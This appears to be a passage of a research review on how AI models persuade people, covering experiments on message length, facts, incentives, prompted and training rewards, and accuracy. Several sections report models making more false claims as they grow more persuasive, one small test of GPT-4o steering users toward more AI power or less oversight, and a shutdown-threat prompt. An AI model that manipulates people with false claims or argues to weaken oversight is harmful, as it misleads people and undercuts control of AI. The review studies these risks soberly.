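The constraint changed at least two things, length and delay, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Shorter messages contain fewer facts, but also fewer arguments and examples, and they leave less room to answer what the persuadee has just said. A wait of a minute and a half might make someone lose interest, regardless of the reply's content. Comparing long and short messages at both speeds would separate the two effects.

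Under the constraint, persuadees' ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how understood they felt fell by 6.8 points, and of enjoyment by 6.4. They rated the AI 7.5 points more human, but it was still less persuasive, so its original advantage can't have come from passing as a person.

The researchers took the larger falls in argument strength and learning as a sign that the constraint worked mainly by removing information. That seems likely, but people would probably also report learning less from a short message if the real problem was its shallow reasoning. The conversations also became less pleasant, which might have had a separate effect.

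### Does the number of facts explain the lead?

Hackenburg and colleagues propose that the AI persuades people by giving them more facts. An automated system extracted the fact-checkable claims from every persuader's messages and checked them by searching the web. The unconstrained AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and the constrained AI made about 12.

They then compared the average number of claims with average persuasive impact across 13 conditions in the first two experiments, covering both humans and AIs. A line fitted to the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average impact (R² = 0.89). Because the scale is logarithmic, the line predicts the same gain from an increase of 5 to 10 claims as from 20 to 40.

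The R² of 0.89 describes differences between only 13 group averages. It does not mean that the number of facts accounts for 89% of the differences between individual conversations, which also depend on the persuadee, the issue and chance. The researchers report the same R² among the human conditions alone, but there were only four of those, and with four data points, two unrelated variables would fit that well by chance about 6% of the time.

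More importantly, nobody randomly assigned persuaders to use more or fewer facts. The persuaders who made the most claims also wrote the most words, and among the humans they had more training, preparation and practice. Any of these could have made them more persuasive. Successful persuasion might also lead to more facts, since a persuadee who is becoming interested will probably keep talking, which gives the persuader time to mention more.

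The researchers tried to address this with a model of individual conversations that included both the number of claims and whether the persuader was human. If facts explain the AI's lead, that lead should vanish once the model accounts for claims. It shrank to 0.9 points, with an interval that included zero. But this result relies on estimating how persuasive a human would be with as many facts as the AI, when debaters made about three claims per conversation and the AI made 37. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the relationship between the number of claims and persuasion.

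When the researchers included the constrained AI, the sign changed. Humans were now 1.4 points more persuasive than their claim counts predicted (−0.1 to 3.0). The second experiment suggests why:

| Persuader | Words per reply | Claims per conversation | Persuasive impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained AI | about 294 | about 37 | about 14 pp |
| Constrained AI | about 51 | about 12 | about 10 pp |
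| Coached debaters | about 61 | between 4 and 5 | about 10 pp |

The number of claims a persuader makes doesn't by itself determine how persuasive they are. The constrained AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and was no more persuasive. Comparing the two AI rows suggests that impact falls by about 2.6 points each time the number of claims halves. If the same pattern held for the debaters, their impact would have been about 6, but it was nearly 10. Perhaps they chose their facts better, or made up for having fewer with other skills. Or perhaps the automated system detected the AI's tidy statements more easily than the debaters' informal ones.

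A better test would change only the facts. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, came closer to this with conspiracy theories. They asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A model then tried to talk them out of it, and they rated their confidence again. In the normal version, the model used reasons and evidence. In other versions, the researchers removed or changed one feature at a time to see which changes made the model less persuasive.

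Telling the model to keep its replies as short as possible roughly halved their length but did not noticeably weaken its persuasive effect. The effect was also not noticeably weaker when the model was told to inform people rather than persuade them, when participants were warned that it would try to change their minds, or when the conversation was presented as a debate. In a second experiment, the effect persisted when a single message written for that participant replaced the whole conversation. The only change that substantially reduced the effect was telling the model to persuade without facts or arguments.

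This supports the idea that content matters more than length. The constrained AI became much less persuasive when its messages got shorter, but Hackenburg and colleagues cut those messages by more than 80%, while Costello and colleagues cut theirs by only half. A model can halve its messages by dropping the padding and keeping its best evidence, but with 51 words it has to leave out evidence as well.

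The experiment may also have missed a modest drop in effectiveness from the shorter replies. Costello and colleagues calculated that about 150 people in each modified version would give them an 80% chance of detecting a halved effect. The short-reply version had 137 people, so a loss of a fifth or a quarter could easily have gone unnoticed.

In the version without facts, the model had to avoid reasoning and counterarguments as well as evidence, so we can't tell which of the three mattered. Facts are also unusually useful in arguments about conspiracy theories, because those theories are claims about what happened. Someone who supports the monarchy, by contrast, may accept every figure about its cost and still want to keep it.

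The experiments make a fairly good case that the AI persuades people largely through the substance it supplies, and that it beats humans because it can supply more in the time available. The evidence that speed and length matter is strong, because Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned them. The evidence that facts explain the AI's lead over humans is weaker. Costello and colleagues suggest that humans might do as well as the AI if they could supply comparable evidence, but they did not test any human persuaders. Researchers could test this by letting human debaters paste in researched paragraphs during the conversation and seeing whether they catch up.

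### Did people notice false claims?

If facts persuade people, it matters whether false claims persuade them too. In the expert experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

Persuadees do not seem to have discounted the false claims much. If they had, the number of accurate claims should have predicted persuasive impact better than the total number of claims, but it predicted it less well. This evidence is indirect, since it again relies on a handful of group averages and on an automated fact-checker that will sometimes be wrong. The result isn't surprising, though, because 37 claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, and the persuadee has to read them and write replies in the same time. Few people could check claims at that rate.

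In the 2025 political study, the more persuasive models also made more inaccurate claims. The UK's AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, cautions in *How do AI models persuade?* against concluding that the inaccuracy made them more persuasive. A model pushed to produce as many facts as possible may make more mistakes. The errors would then be a by-product of the method that makes it persuasive, and an equally quick but more careful model could persuade people just as well.

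## Does paying the human participants change the result?

Outperforming human persuaders shows little if they had no reason to try. Someone who earns a flat fee for an online study gets the same money for one lazy sentence as for three careful paragraphs, so many will write the sentence. A language model writes long, fluent replies without being paid. Liu and colleagues raise this objection to earlier experiments, including the GPT-4 debates run by Salvi and colleagues. In response, Liu's team and Hackenburg's team both offered human persuaders money for success, and the AI still won. But neither team compared persuaders who could earn a bonus with similar people who couldn't, so we don't know how much difference the money made.

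### A quiz with prizes for both sides

The quiz experiment first appeared in May 2025, with Philipp Schoenegger as lead author, and the latest version adds a second model. For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 1,242 Americans through Prolific and randomly assigned 354 to be persuaders and 888 to be quiz takers. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024.

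Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers. Some were ordinary trivia. Others paired the right answer with an invented one, for example by asking whether the Incas or the non-existent "Shiamesh" lacked a written language. The rest were forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. For each question, software randomly chose which answer the persuader had to argue for. It also showed the persuader which answer was right (or, for forecasts, the recent trend), so knowing less can't explain why the human persuaders lost. The pair had two to three minutes per question.

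Every participant earned £5 for about half an hour. The 50 most persuasive persuaders each got another £10, as did the 50 most accurate quiz takers who had a partner and the 25 most accurate who worked alone.

Some human persuaders lied enthusiastically. One told a quiz taker that Darwin had sailed on the *Terrier*, named after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog, and claimed to have read all of Darwin's letters to the captain. On the same question, Claude told a much more plausible lie, replacing Darwin's ship, the *Beagle*, with Captain Cook's *Endeavour*.

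| | Claude | Human persuaders | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance rate, all questions | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 pp (4.7 to 10.6) |
| Compliance rate, arguing for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 pp (0.8 to 6.1) |
| Compliance rate, arguing for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 pp (5.9 to 14.8) |

Claude's lead was largest when it argued for wrong answers. Its lead when arguing for correct answers is less certain, partly because many questions were too easy to leave much room for persuasion. When the researchers dropped the 12 questions that more than 90% of people answered correctly on their own, Claude's lead on correct answers fell to 2.7 points and was no longer significant. Its lead on wrong answers stayed at almost 10 points.

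Accuracy followed the same pattern. Quiz takers working alone were right 70.2% of the time. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. With human persuaders, the figures were 78.0% and 62.4%. (Accuracy and compliance don't match exactly because the researchers scored compliance on forecasts against the recent trend and accuracy against what actually happened.) Persuaders argued for the truth about half the time, so the gains and losses from human persuaders cancelled out, and their partners were about as accurate overall as people working alone. Claude's partners were slightly less accurate, at about 69%.

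Claude's lead over human persuaders also shrank during the quiz, starting at about 13 points on the first question and falling by about one point with each further question, which implies a lead of about 4 points by the tenth. The human persuaders stayed about as persuasive throughout. Claude became less persuasive only when it argued for wrong answers, and quiz takers who had already resisted one of its false arguments were harder to persuade afterwards, probably because they had learned that a confident partner could be wrong. Ten questions are too few to tell whether the lead would have disappeared, but the decline suggests that results from a single encounter can overstate how persuasive an AI would be with someone who deals with it repeatedly and can catch its mistakes.

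### DeepSeek, and the case for confidence

In a follow-up, 374 quiz takers chatted with DeepSeek v3 and 185 worked alone. Questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories replaced the forecasts. Compared with working alone, chatting with DeepSeek raised accuracy by 8.3 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 17.5 points when it argued for wrong ones. DeepSeek was more persuasive than the human persuaders when arguing for wrong answers, but not when arguing for right ones. This comparison is weaker than the one with Claude because the human persuaders all came from the first experiment.

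The researchers first explained Claude's win by pointing to its longer and more complex messages, but in the latest version of the paper they put more weight on conviction. Claude used more "maximizers", such as "absolutely" and "completely", while the humans used about 40% more hedging words than the models. In their analysis, maximizers accounted for part of Claude's lead, and message length no longer did once they considered several features together.

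This is only a correlation, and the expert experiments contradict it, so confidence is unlikely to be a general explanation. In those experiments, the AI used fewer maximizers than the human persuaders, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that adjusting for the language of conviction did not reduce its lead. Confidence might still matter in a quiz, where people have two minutes and cannot look anything up, and a partner's tone is one of the few clues to whether they know the answer.

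### How much did the persuaders stand to gain?

The £10 prize was twice the basic fee, and Liu and colleagues report that messages they received from participants suggested it was a strong incentive. But only 50 of the 354 persuaders won one, so the prizes averaged £1.41 per persuader, or 14p per question. Each persuader's ranking also depended on a single quiz taker, so anyone with a stubborn partner could see early that they were unlikely to win.

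The human persuaders wrote about 14 words per question on average, while Claude wrote about 70. Two minutes is enough time to type more than 14 words, even while taking turns. They may have thought a short answer was enough, or not cared much about a one-in-seven chance of £10. They were "incentivized" in the sense that the researchers offered them a reward, but we can only guess how hard they tried.

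The expert experiments offered a good deal more:

| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Average bonus per conversation | Prizes | Preparation and practice | Persuasive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 | None | £10 for the top 10% | None | 4.7 pp |
| Tournament winners | £24 | About £8 | £1,000, £750, £500 and £250 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 pp |
| Elite debaters | £30 | About £8.50 | Same four prizes | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 pp |
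| Coached debaters | £30 | About £10 | Same four prizes | 16 hours of paid preparation, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 pp |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | None | Same four prizes | A week's notice | 6.9 pp |

For each conversation, tournament winners and debaters earned a bonus of £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI. The debaters averaged £8.50, which implies that they were about 57% as effective as the AI.

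At £30 an hour, a debater earned about £7 in basic pay for a 14-minute conversation, so the bonus more than doubled it. The AI moved people about 13.9 points in the first two experiments, so each extra point of persuasive impact was worth about £1.08 per conversation (£15 ÷ 13.9). Over the first experiment, the average debater earned £159 in these bonuses, and one who came first would have earned another £1,000. That seems enough to make most people try. Human persuaders also didn't show the fatigue over successive conversations that we might expect if they had stopped caring.

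However, the debaters did not find out how persuasive they had been until the researchers gave them the coaching tool. Before that, they had a reason to work harder but little way of learning which of their arguments worked.

### Why the effect of pay is still unknown

Measuring the effect of pay requires comparing people who differ only in what they could earn. The quiz doesn't allow this comparison because every human persuader could win the same prize. The expert experiments had several levels of pay, but the groups also differed in skill, preparation, practice and how they were selected.

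Elite debaters outperformed random laypeople by 3.6 points (8.3 − 4.7). Some of that gap may be due to the bonuses, but the debaters also had far more experience and preparation, and they had chosen the issues. Even if the bonuses explained all 3.6 points, which is implausible, they would account for less than half of the AI's 8.2-point lead over the laypeople.

Money could have a larger effect than this result suggests. The laypeople could win a small prize too, so the comparison is between weak and strong incentives. Laypeople might also respond more to a large bonus than debaters do, since people who have spent years competing for trophies may try hard without one.

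We also can't learn much about the effect of pay from the canvassers, who earned more than four times the debaters' hourly rate and were, if anything, slightly less persuasive. They received £140 an hour however well they did, and the four prizes were their only reward for success. The high hourly rate therefore gave them a reason to take part, but no particular reason to be persuasive.

I doubt larger bonuses would have let the debaters catch up. They matched the AI only when it had to write at their length and speed, and no bonus would let anyone write 300 words in a second. The objection about motivation is stronger for the quiz, where the prizes were small and the human persuaders wrote very little. Claude's lead there was real, but it might have been considerably smaller against people who had more to gain.

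### When the persuadee has money at stake

Money might also make persuadees more careful. But in the quiz, Claude still lowered accuracy by 15 points when it argued for wrong answers, even though every quiz taker could earn a bonus for accuracy. The bonuses may have made the drop smaller, but we can't tell without a comparison group that wasn't offered them.

The stakes were also low. Anyone who suspected they had already got two or three answers wrong had little reason to think hard about the next one. About 7% of quiz takers with a partner won a prize (50 of 708), compared with about 14% of those working alone (25 of 180). If people sensed these odds, those working alone had more reason to concentrate, and the experiment would slightly exaggerate the harm done by deceptive persuaders and understate the help given by truthful ones.

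Even a large bonus for accuracy might not make people more sceptical. If you don't know who painted *The Scream* and your partner seems to, taking their advice is a reasonable way to try to win the money. The bonus also gives people a reason to think about the advice, and some will be convinced when they do.

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion in a game where both sides could earn money on every round. The persuadee chooses between three policy proposals, each of which would raise or lower three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, and the persuadee is missing four of them. By design, the persuadee starts out preferring one proposal, would switch to the persuader's favourite after learning two particular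 facts, and would switch to a third after learning everything. To succeed, the persuader therefore has to reveal some facts and hide others. In half of the conditions, the persuader can see what the persuadee knows and wants, and in the other half they have to find out.

In the first experiment, the persuadee was a program that always chose the best option given the facts it had. When its preferences were hidden, human persuaders succeeded 29% of the time and OpenAI's o3 6%. The humans asked more questions, while o3 gave away more facts. When the preferences were visible, o3 succeeded 65% of the time and the humans 22%.

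In the second experiment, people took the program's place and acted on preferences the researchers assigned them. Participants earned $15 an hour. Persuaders got an extra $1 each time their partner chose the proposal they were promoting, and persuadees got $1 each time they made the best choice for themselves. When preferences were hidden, o3 succeeded in 51% of games and human persuaders in 34%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When preferences were visible, o3 succeeded in 66% and human persuaders in 35%, a statistically significant difference.

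The persuadees almost never chose a worse option for themselves than the program would have picked with the same facts. They still earned an average bonus of only $0.09, compared with $0.55 for human persuaders. Paying persuadees may encourage them to weigh the facts carefully, but it doesn't help with facts that the persuader has left out.

A third experiment asked people to use their own preferences, which the researchers estimated from a survey. When preferences were visible, o3 succeeded in 94% of games and human persuaders succeeded in 54%, though o3's figure comes from only 18 games. When preferences were hidden, the rates were close, at 43% for o3 and 37% for humans.

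Moore and colleagues had to discard most of their data from both experiments with people:

| | Assigned preferences | Own preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Games started | 413 | 422 |
| Discarded because the game was unfinished | 47 | 52 |
| Discarded because the persuadee's first choice did not fit their preferences | 182 | 224 |
| Games kept | 184 (45%) | 146 (35%) |

Persuadees made their first choice before receiving any messages, so a persuader's arguments could not have caused the larger group of exclusions. That makes these exclusions less worrying than if people had dropped out halfway through an argument. In the experiment with people's own preferences, o3's lead with visible preferences also remained significant when the researchers relaxed the exclusions. But the results describe people who understood the game, and the game was clearly confusing. With assigned preferences, half of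 the finished games (182 of 366) began with the persuadee picking the wrong option, so offering $1 for a correct final choice did not ensure that everyone understood the game.

### How to find out what pay does

No experiment on AI persuasion seems to randomly assign pay to persuaders or the people they try to persuade, although one may exist in the economics literature. The newest experiments vary other things. For example, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) has four groups, which differ in whether the adviser is a person or GPT-5 and whether the advice is always or only sometimes helpful.

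A good test would recruit all the human persuaders at the same advertised rate and give them the same preparation. Otherwise, higher pay might attract better persuaders, and we would mistake their talent for the effect of the bonus. Software would then randomly offer some of them a bonus that depends on their persuasive impact, and others a fixed sum equal to the average bonus, so that only the incentive to persuade differs. A third group with a much larger bonus would show whether higher stakes matter.

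The AI persuader would be the same throughout, so any improvement by the human persuaders would reduce its lead by the same amount. For example, if the AI moved people 13 points, humans on fixed pay moved them 5, and humans with a bonus moved them 7, the bonus would reduce the AI's lead from 8 points to 6.

The timing of the offer matters too. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants who couldn't find a human partner within three minutes went to the AI instead, and they made up 66 of the 141 people in the AI groups. If a bonus made human persuaders more likely to be available, a rule like this would put different kinds of persuadees in the bonus and no-bonus groups. Researchers could avoid the problem by matching each pair before telling the persuader what they could earn.

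The main obstacle is probably size. Suppose that individual changes in agreement have a standard deviation of 23 points, as in the worked example of driving charges. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, each group needs roughly this many conversations:

conversations per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 23² ÷ effect²

Detecting an effect of 2 points would take about 2,100 conversations per group, and detecting an effect of 1 point would take about 8,300. The expert experiments had about 1,000 conversations per human group. The true requirement would be higher, because each persuader holds several conversations, which are not independent.

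Testing the effect of paying the people being persuaded would be easier, because their bonus could vary from question to question. In a quiz, a correct answer could be worth nothing on some questions and £2 on others, without the persuader knowing which. If people rejected more false arguments when the stakes were higher but still accepted true ones, the money would have improved their judgment. If they rejected more of both, it would only have made them more suspicious. This method needs questions with right answers, so it can't test whether money would make people harder to persuade on matters of opinion, such as the monarchy.

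## Does offering the model a reward make it more persuasive?

Promising a language model money has made little difference to its test scores, and no experiment seems to have checked whether it makes the model better at changing people's minds. Scoring replies for persuasiveness, and using the scores to train a model or choose which reply to send, does make the replies more persuasive. In the largest study in which models tried to persuade people, the biggest gain from this was about 3 points on a 100-point scale.

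### Why a promise might change the reply

A promised reward is a sentence in the prompt, such as an offer of $1,000 for a correct answer, and nobody pays the model. But the model learned to write by predicting text that people wrote, and in that text good pay often goes with careful work. Mentioning money might therefore make a careful reply more likely, much as a formal question tends to get a formal answer. This wouldn't require the model to have any desire for money. Mentioning money could also make the reply worse, since people mention huge sums in scams and jokes too.

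Whether promising a model a reward makes it more persuasive has to be tested by experiment. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Effort* that a promise should do nothing, because a model has no effort to hold back. Unlike a person, who can concentrate harder after hearing about a bonus, a model runs the same fixed procedure whatever the prompt says about pay. They are right that a reward can't work by overcoming a model's boredom or fatigue. But a promise could still have an effect, because the words in a prompt affect what a model writes, and a model that reasons before answering can produce more reasoning or less.

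### Tips, threats and test scores

The idea of tipping spread after a social media post in late 2023 claimed that ChatGPT gave better answers when offered money. Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, tested it on 11 tasks, such as spotting sarcasm and answering questions about a passage. ChatGPT's accuracy stayed between 78.0% and 78.3% whether the prompt included a refusal to tip or an offer of up to $1,000. The smallest Llama 2 model got 41.8% right with no mention of tips, 35.3% with a refusal, and 52.6% with an offer of $10. However, the largest Llama 2 model did worse as the tip grew, falling from 62.1% at $1 to 56.9% at $1,000. These models were probably reacting to changes in wording rather than to the offer of money, since rephrasing the question as a command also raised the smallest model's accuracy, to 49.4%.

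Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School ran a more careful test in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* (2025). They gave five models 198 PhD-level science questions and asked each question 25 times per prompt, for a total of 4,950 answers for each combination of model and prompt. They compared a plain prompt with eight others, including offers of a $1,000 or trillion-dollar tip and threats to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy. They also used 100 engineering questions.

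Neither tips nor threats had a reliable effect. Testing eight prompts on five models gave 40 comparisons with the plain prompt for each set of questions, so we would expect about two significant differences by chance. There were five on the science questions and ten on the engineering ones, and in some of these the models did worse than with the plain prompt. One prompt opened with an email warning that the model would be shut down unless it answered correctly every time, and the two Gemini models sometimes responded to the email instead of the question.

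One prompt did raise Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on the engineering questions, by close to 10 percentage points. It described an expert who desperately needed money for their mother's cancer treatment and would earn $1 billion for doing the task well. The other four models showed no comparable gain. We can't attribute Gemini's gain to the money, because the prompt also told the model that it was an expert and asked it to complete the task fully.

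Meincke and colleagues also report that prompts changed accuracy on individual questions by as much as 36 points, in both directions. Much of this could be chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 25 answers will differ by 36 points or more about 1.5% of the time, and the researchers made thousands of such comparisons. Someone who tries a prompt on only a few questions could easily conclude that it works when it doesn't.

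*Artificial Effort* used newer models and a cleaner design. Belotti and colleagues gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, including adding numbers, solving small Sudoku puzzles and counting the zeros in a table. They varied whether the prompt promised $0.50 per correct answer or said there was no payment, and whether it told the model that it was a human participant. The average accuracy was almost identical throughout:

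| | No payment | $0.50 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 68.1% | 68.6% |
| "Human participant" prompt | 68.6% | 68.6% |

A neutral prompt that mentioned neither money nor humans got 68.5%. Each figure comes from 3,680 answers, so the margin of error on the difference between any two is about 2 points, which rules out a large average effect but not a small one. (Several p-values in the paper are greater than 1, which is impossible, but the averages are so close that little depends on them.)

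The models also had limited room to improve, since they got at least 90% right on four of the eight tasks under the neutral prompt. The researchers marked an answer wrong if its total length, including the reasoning, exceeded a fixed limit. If a promise had made a model reason for longer, this limit could have hidden the benefit.

Offering money can make the output slightly worse. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), the small model Mistral 7B rated its motivation higher before the task when the prompt offered money (85.0, versus 81.0 without an offer). But its performance score fell about 2%, from 5.105 to 5.010, and its answers were a little shorter. A model's description of its own motivation is therefore a poor guide to what it will do.

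All of these experiments measured accuracy or task performance, and none measured whether anyone changed their opinion. Most of the questions have one right answer, which the model either can or can't work out, but a persuasive message can always be improved. A promised reward that made a model write more, or include more evidence, might therefore make it more persuasive even if it didn't improve its Sudoku results.

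### Offering a good cause

A computer program has no obvious use for a tip, but it might favour other outcomes, such as a donation to charity. Some researchers have tried offering these instead. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a "utility-behavior gap", as its subtitle puts it, between the outcomes that models prefer and how they perform when offered those outcomes.

In one part of that work, every prompt described a competition with the same prize, funding for a healthcare programme at a children's hospital. Some prompts also included a passage about how important it was to do well. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated texts. In paired comparisons, the versions written with the added passage won 76.8% of the time (95% interval 71.8 to 81.8), where 50% would mean no effect. They were clearly better in 25 of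 the 28 combinations of model and task.

This is the best evidence that models don't always produce their best work. It also suggests that any improvement in a model's writing from a promise of money might come from the emphasis on doing well rather than the payment. Writing a grant abstract is closer to persuasion than solving a Sudoku is, but the comparisons measured the quality of the writing, not its effect on readers' views.

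A donation can be offered to a hospital, which, unlike a model, can receive money. But the model gets only the text of the offer and usually can't check whether anyone pays. A real offer and a false one should therefore produce the same reply, unless the model has some evidence that the researchers keep their word. Making the promised donation is still a good idea, because it is honest and because later models may learn from published accounts of how researchers behaved.

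### The missing experiment

In the incentivised quiz, human persuaders and quiz takers received the bonuses. No experiment appears to have randomly varied whether an AI persuader was promised a reward and measured the effect on the people it tried to persuade, although the literature is growing fast and one may exist.

It would be easy to run. Every persuadee would have an ordinary conversation with the same model about the same policies, and software would randomly choose one of four hidden instructions:

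- be as persuasive as possible
- the same, plus $1,000 if the person's agreement rises
- the same, plus a reminder that doing well is very important
- the same, plus a donation to a named charity if the person's agreement rises, which the researchers would then make

If the $1,000 version beat the first version but not the third, encouragement would explain the result as well as money would. The researchers should also count false claims, since a model might respond to a large prize by inventing evidence. They would need to test several models and wordings, because a sentence that improves one model's performance can worsen another's.

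Detecting a difference of 1 point would take about 8,300 conversations per version, as with bonuses for humans, or about 33,000 in all. That would be expensive with human persuaders but is realistic with a model, since the 2025 political study collected more than 91,000 conversations.

Promising the model money would probably do little to make it more persuasive. The model's first instruction is already to be as persuasive as possible, and the offer adds no information about how to do that.

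### What a training reward does

A training reward is a score that changes the model itself, and the prompt need never mention it. Cheng and You used reinforcement learning to train models in a game between a sender, which writes a message, and a receiver, which then chooses one of seven positions from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The score was:

reward = sender's payoff after the message − sender's expected payoff without it

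If the receiver would otherwise have chosen position 3 and chooses 5 after reading the message, the reward is 2. A message that doesn't change the receiver's choice gets a reward of 0, and one that moves the choice in the wrong direction gets a negative reward. The training adjusted only the sender, so it could not increase the reward by making the receiver easier to persuade.

After training, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) persuaded about as well as much larger models. But the receivers were also language models, so the sender might have learned tricks that work only on language models. The improvement did carry over to receivers the sender had not trained against, and 45 people who looked at transcripts judged the receivers' changes of position mostly reasonable. Neither check shows that the trained sender would persuade a human.

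The 2025 political study, published in *Science*, did test persuasion on people. Its total of 76,977 participants counts some people more than once, and 42,357 different people took part. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making a model more persuasive.

The first was supervised fine-tuning, which trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This raised persuasive impact by only 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Perhaps many of those conversations succeeded because the persuadee was easy to persuade, in which case imitating them would teach a model little.

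The second method used a separate program, called a reward model, to choose among the persuader's 12 drafts per turn (20 in the last experiment). The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how much the person's opinion had changed. It made two open Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. It added only 0.6 points for commercial models such as GPT-4.5, possibly because their drafts were similar to one another.

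Using a reward model only to choose between drafts is a fairly weak use of a reward, because the reply can't be better than the best draft. Reinforcement learning can improve the drafts themselves. A developer could therefore probably achieve larger gains by training on human responses, but how much larger is unknown.

### How large is a 51% gain?

Hackenburg and colleagues report that training methods raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%, both in relative terms. The best prompt, an instruction to provide facts and evidence, moved people 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from an instruction only to be persuasive. The 51% seems to describe the smallest Llama model in the training experiment, whose effect rose from about 6 points to about 9 with the reward model.

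| Change | Impact without it | Impact with it | Gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to use information | 8.3 pp | 10.6 pp | 2.3 pp | 27% |
| Reward model, two Llama models | 7.3 pp | 9.6 pp | 2.3 pp | 32% |
| Reward model, commercial models | 9.8 pp | 10.4 pp | 0.6 pp | 6% |
| Ten times more computing power in training (predicted) | 10.6 pp | 12.2 pp | 1.6 pp | 15% |
| Personal information about the persuadee | 8.5 pp | 8.9 pp | 0.4 pp | 5% |

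Personal information helped less than Salvi and colleagues' GPT-4 debates might suggest. The researchers tried putting it in the prompt, in the training examples and in the reward model, and none of these added more than 1 point.

Whether training methods matter more than scale depends on how large a difference in scale we consider. A tenfold increase in computing power predicts a gain of 1.6 points, but a hundredfold increase predicts 3.2, which is more than the reward model's average gain. The models in the study spanned a more than 10,000-fold range, so the same trend implies a gap of over 6 points between the smallest and the largest. Scale matters less when choosing between today's leading models, where the developers' own training can make a bigger difference. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, although the researchers believe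 the two were the same size.

The benefit of the information prompt may not be general either. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) used the same prompt in an experiment with 12,988 Americans and found no overall advantage over a plain request to persuade. With GPT-4.1, the information prompt raised the share of people on the model's side by 12.7 percentage points, less than the 17.1 points for the plain request. The information prompt's small gains for Claude, Gemini and Grok could be due to chance. The experiment covered only two issues, the minimum wage and university fees for illegal immigrants, so it doesn't overturn a result from 707 issues. But it shows that a prompt that works well for one model can fail for another.

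### The cost in accuracy

More persuasive versions of a model also tended to get more of their facts wrong. Across the 2025 study, the automated fact-checker rated 81% of claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share of claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62% with the information prompt. The reward model lowered the accuracy of the Llama models' claims by 2.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning on successful conversations raised it by 4.9 points but did not make the models significantly more persuasive.

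To test whether inaccurate claims make a model more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to use made-up information. The model became, if anything, slightly less persuasive (by 0.7 points, not significant). This supports the view that errors are a by-product of making so many claims, but the test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points.

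The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the best model, prompt, training and personal information. They predicted which conversations would be most persuasive, then measured how far the top 500 had moved people. The average was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for all conversations. Among people in the top 500 who had disagreed at the start, it was 26.1. In the top 500 conversations, 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. A campaign that rewards a model only for changing minds may therefore spread false claims even if it doesn't ask for them.

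### When the model has a stake

A model might also argue harder when the outcome affects it, such as a decision on whether to restrict AI. In a small 2026 project, a researcher tested this by asking GPT-4o for its opinion on 20 decisions in AI safety research, under four introductions that suggested either a test or real use. Another copy of GPT-4o judged whether each answer pushed the user towards giving AI more power or less oversight. The researcher expected GPT-4o to push users this way more often in apparent real use, but found that it did so more often in apparent tests (p = 0.028).

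This evidence is very thin. The project collected only 20 answers per introduction, all from a single run, and GPT-4o played the user, the persuader and the judge. Because the prompt was a request for an opinion, some of the apparent persuasion may just have been GPT-4o answering the question. Nobody measured whether a human changed their mind. GPT-4o also had a stake in every topic, so the project couldn't show that having a stake made any difference.

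The shutdown email in the Wharton report also put the models' own survival at stake, and it distracted some of them, making them less accurate. A proper test would have a model argue for the same policy with many people, and randomly vary whether the model is told that the result will decide if the developer replaces it. The researchers would also need a version with an equally dramatic consequence for someone else, to tell whether any gain in persuasiveness came from self-interest or from a general response to high stakes.

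## What changes if the AI can offer its audience money?

An AI that can offer people money could probably get more of them to do what it asks, even if its arguments are no more convincing. The size of this effect is unknown. No randomised experiment on AI persuasion seems to have let the AI pay the people it was talking to, though economists or marketing researchers may have run one.

The closest experiment is in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026). Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of it to give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, and others with a person. The money was real, but the researchers supplied it, and the adviser couldn't offer participants more for choosing one way or the other.

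### Does a payment change minds or only behaviour?

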